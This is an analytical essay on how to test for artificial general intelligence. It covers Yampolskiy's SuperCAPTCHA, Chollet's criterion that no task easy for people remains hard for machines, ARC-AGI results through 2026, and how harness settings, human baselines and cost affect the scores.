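Yampolskiy's SuperCAPTCHA was meant to be a test that narrow programs could not pass. He imagined an inventor who has built an AGI alone and fears that a company or a government will steal it. The inventor wants credit for the machine without letting anyone examine it, so outsiders can judge only its answers, and they may suspect that people are secretly writing them.

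Yampolskiy borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs, a method in cryptography for convincing someone that you have a proof without revealing it. The prover splits the proof into pieces and hides each one. The verifier picks a piece at random, and the prover uncovers it. A single piece does not reveal the proof, but if every piece the verifier picks is sound, the whole proof probably is too.

In his version, the machine solves a huge number of instances of an AI-complete problem, meaning one so general that solving it would amount to solving every problem people can solve. Human graders then check a few random answers. To rule out hidden human helpers, he made the test too large for all of humanity to finish in the time the machine takes. If the test requires 50 billion hours of human work and the answers arrive after one hour, people cannot have produced them, because the 7 billion people then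 alive could have supplied only 7 billion hours.

His other example is to label and describe 100 billion random images in two minutes. Split among 7 billion people, that is about 14 images each, which would take about 14 minutes at a minute per image but only 71 seconds at five seconds per image. The test therefore rules out human labor only if the graders require detailed descriptions. That requirement also rules out most mixtures of machine and human work. Even if the machine left only 1% of the images to people, the inventor would need 500 million helpers, each describing one image a minute.

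The size of the test addresses the problem of helpers, but it doesn't make the test better evidence of generality. Yampolskiy assumes that any AI software can outpace people by any desired factor on fast enough hardware, and the same is true of narrow software. If a program describes one image per second, about 830 million copies running at once could describe all 100 billion images in two minutes, even though each copy could only describe images.

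A test of that size would contain very unusual pictures, but almost all of this extra variety would go unmarked because the graders look at only a few pictures. A subject that appears in one photograph in a million would turn up 100,000 times, but graders who checked 300 pictures would have about a 0.03% chance of seeing it.

The comparison with zero-knowledge proofs also fails at the last step. The cryptographic method guarantees that sound pieces form a valid proof, whereas good descriptions of images show only that the machine describes images well. Inferring general intelligence from this requires assuming that describing images is AI-complete, which the graders' checks do not test.

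Later models cast doubt on the idea that describing images requires general intelligence, at least when the descriptions only have to satisfy a grader. General-purpose models now routinely describe photographs, and GPT-5 could do so in 2025 even though it stored no new long-term memories. Yampolskiy could answer that GPT-5 had not solved the full problem, since its vision was still limited and it would have failed on some images. This is reasonable, but a few hundred spot checks might not have included any of those images.

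He also proposed having the machine write a book as good as a human author's, or a program that simulates human-level intelligence. He noted that people cannot yet write such a program. Writing one is therefore not an AI-complete problem by his definition, which requires that people be able to solve the problem.

### When nobody can find another gap

Whenever machines pass a test, someone looks for a new task that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can find such a task. He wrote this in December 2024 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, after OpenAI's o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a benchmark he had devised. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version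 of the benchmark. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports that four months later o3 at its medium setting scored 3% on that version, while the average person scored 60%.

The criterion has an advantage over any single CAPTCHA because a programmer can write a dedicated solver for a known puzzle, but not for one that someone will invent next year to defeat that solver.

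### How ARC-AGI works

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees usually two to six pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that scattered squares drop to the bottom edge, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get the result exactly right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

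ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so they have to try things, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. According to Chollet (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on "core knowledge", meaning basic notions such as what an object is.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

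score = (human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the machine's number and squaring the result, to penalise programs that try everything. A machine that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore gets 1% for the level, even though it finished. This means that a low score does not give the share of levels a model completed.

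| Version | People | Best machine results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% (two testers) | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average; at least two people solved each task | 91.25% in the ARC Prize competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | 100% when the model keeps its reasoning between moves; 81.2% under standard settings |

The human results for ARC-AGI-1 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The newest figures are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

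"Easy for people" is a fair description of ARC-AGI-1 if the two testers were typical. It overstates how easy ARC-AGI-2 is, since the average person fails two tasks in five. At least two people solved each task, but this shows only that the tasks can be solved without training. A machine that scores 91.25% has done much better than an ordinary person on the same kind of puzzle.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has been described in two ways. At the launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median player among those who completed the level, based on tests with about 500 members of the public. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player needs 40. A machine that takes 40 actions scores 25% against the first baseline and 100% against the second. GPT-6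 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than the median player on average, or about 19 in this example, so it would score 100% against either baseline. A median baseline also means that about half of the people who finish a level score below 100% on it, so Claude's 81.2% may well be better than many people would do.

### How quickly the gap closed

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 attempts by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure in which a model correctly saw the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up, recording details such as its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced, and wrote down each game's mechanics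 as logical rules.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported in April that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize had said at the launch, and repeated in September, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

A high score on a test is weak evidence of general intelligence if a narrow system can also earn it, as one did on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its developers trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after roughly four hours on a single chip. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 and can do nothing besides ARC puzzles.

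ARC-AGI-3 seems harder to pass in this way. In an experiment at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used software written specially for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one with the same software. GPT-6 Astra had no such software in the official test, and playing games of this sort is only a minor part of what it does.

### A search that never ends

Chollet's criterion is met only if no possible task is easy for people and hard for machines. One such task is enough to show that it hasn't been met, but repeatedly failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The gap between people and machines on ARC-AGI-3 looked wide in March and had nearly disappeared by September, but someone may soon find another task with a wide gap.

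Science accepts many general claims without checking every case. Everyone believes that copper conducts electricity, for example, though nobody has tested every piece. Similarly, if able people search hard for a remaining gap in a machine's abilities and keep failing, that is good evidence of general intelligence. It is better evidence than success on the same number of randomly chosen tasks, because the searchers test where they expect a weakness. Chollet used the word "impossible", but "very difficult despite serious effort" would be nearly as good a standard and can be tested.

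To test whether the gap between people and models is closing, designers would have to report how many puzzle ideas they discarded because models could already solve them. They normally publish a benchmark when models do badly on it and drop the other ideas, so the published record consists almost entirely of puzzles that models fail. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, for instance, kept only types of puzzle that one of Google's models mostly failed. If designers had to discard two ideas for each one they kept in 2026, and thirty for each one in 2027, the gap would be closing, even though both years ended with a new benchmark that models failed.

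The plans for the next version, ARC-AGI-4, are a small piece of evidence of this kind. It is due in early 2027 and is aimed at what its organisers call the "invention gap". Faisal says its tasks require genuinely new ideas. People often invent things, such as a game to keep a bored child busy, and tasks at that level would fit the criterion. But if the new tasks need the kind of idea that most people never have, ARC-AGI will no longer be a test of what is easy for people. That might mean that easy puzzles that machines can't solve have become hard to find.

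### Which tasks count

Physical tasks such as tying a shoelace should not count towards AGI, because AGI concerns cognitive tasks. Most people can tie a shoelace in a few seconds and a chatbot without a robot body cannot, but a paralysed person who cannot tie one is no less intelligent. If such tasks counted, machines would fall short of people until robots were as dexterous as people.

The distinction is less clear for tasks on a screen. Moving a slider the way a person would, as *HLL* required, is more like tying a shoelace than solving a puzzle. Clicking the right icon is harder to classify, because a model can fail by misjudging where the icon is.

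The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two of its own settings. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move, whereas the official software discarded it after every action. The other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a similar change.

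Chollet's answer was to rule out software that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but to allow general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them along with the cost. This distinction seems right. ARC Prize still publishes scores under its standard settings, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, because they allow a like-for-like comparison between companies. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. For a comparison with people, though, the score under general settings is better, since the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move.

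Rules about special software will be hard to apply, because good general software can also help a lot. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though some of the rise came from rerunning games with low scores and keeping the better result. Writing down a theory and testing it is useful far beyond ARC-AGI-3, but the researchers had the benchmark in mind when they built the software.

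ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its score measures efficiency in actions, not money, and the machines cost much more than people. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000. Even if that had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, it would be about $139 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. This gap may not last, because prices for a given level of ability tend to fall quickly, and most people would not call a machine less intelligent because its electricity was expensive. Speed also matters to an employer, but a machine can be slow and still have general intelligence.

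Long tasks are a more serious omission. Most people can easily remember over several months how each colleague likes to receive bad news, but no puzzle that takes minutes can test this. Long tasks are therefore a good first place to look for evidence against the claim that the gap has closed.

### Failing odd puzzles while doing most work

A machine might do nearly all human work better than people and still fail a puzzle that a child can solve. Chollet's criterion, read strictly, would then imply that AGI had not arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol came fairly close to this situation in July 2026. Alberto writes that it could tackle research problems in mathematics and had, according to OpenAI, carried out part of another model's training by itself, yet it scored 7.8% on games that people can beat without much trouble.

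The same standard would count against people if it used tasks that are easy for machines. Most people can't repeat a fifty-digit number after one reading, which a language model does easily, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo objects more broadly to measuring machines against people, because it leaves researchers with nothing to measure once machines are ahead. He prefers tests whose difficulty comes from the task, such as images with more objects or with objects that look more alike.

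Chollet can reply that he only said how we would *know* that AGI had arrived. Closing the gap would be a sufficient sign, but a machine that still fails a few odd puzzles might be an AGI that we cannot yet recognise by this method. This reply answers the objection, but it means we can no longer use the criterion to argue that a machine is not AGI just because it fails a puzzle.

He could also say that some odd failures matter more than they seem to. The games in ARC-AGI-3 look trivial, but a model that can't work out an unfamiliar game may also struggle in a new job where nobody has written down the rules. Other failures, such as misreading a font, are limited to the task at hand. One way to distinguish the two kinds is to fix the immediate cause and see what else improves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose about fivefold when OpenAI's settings let it keep its reasoning between moves, so a good part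 of the July failure came from lost memory. It still fell more than 60 points short of full marks, and that remaining gap is better evidence that the model lacked something more general.
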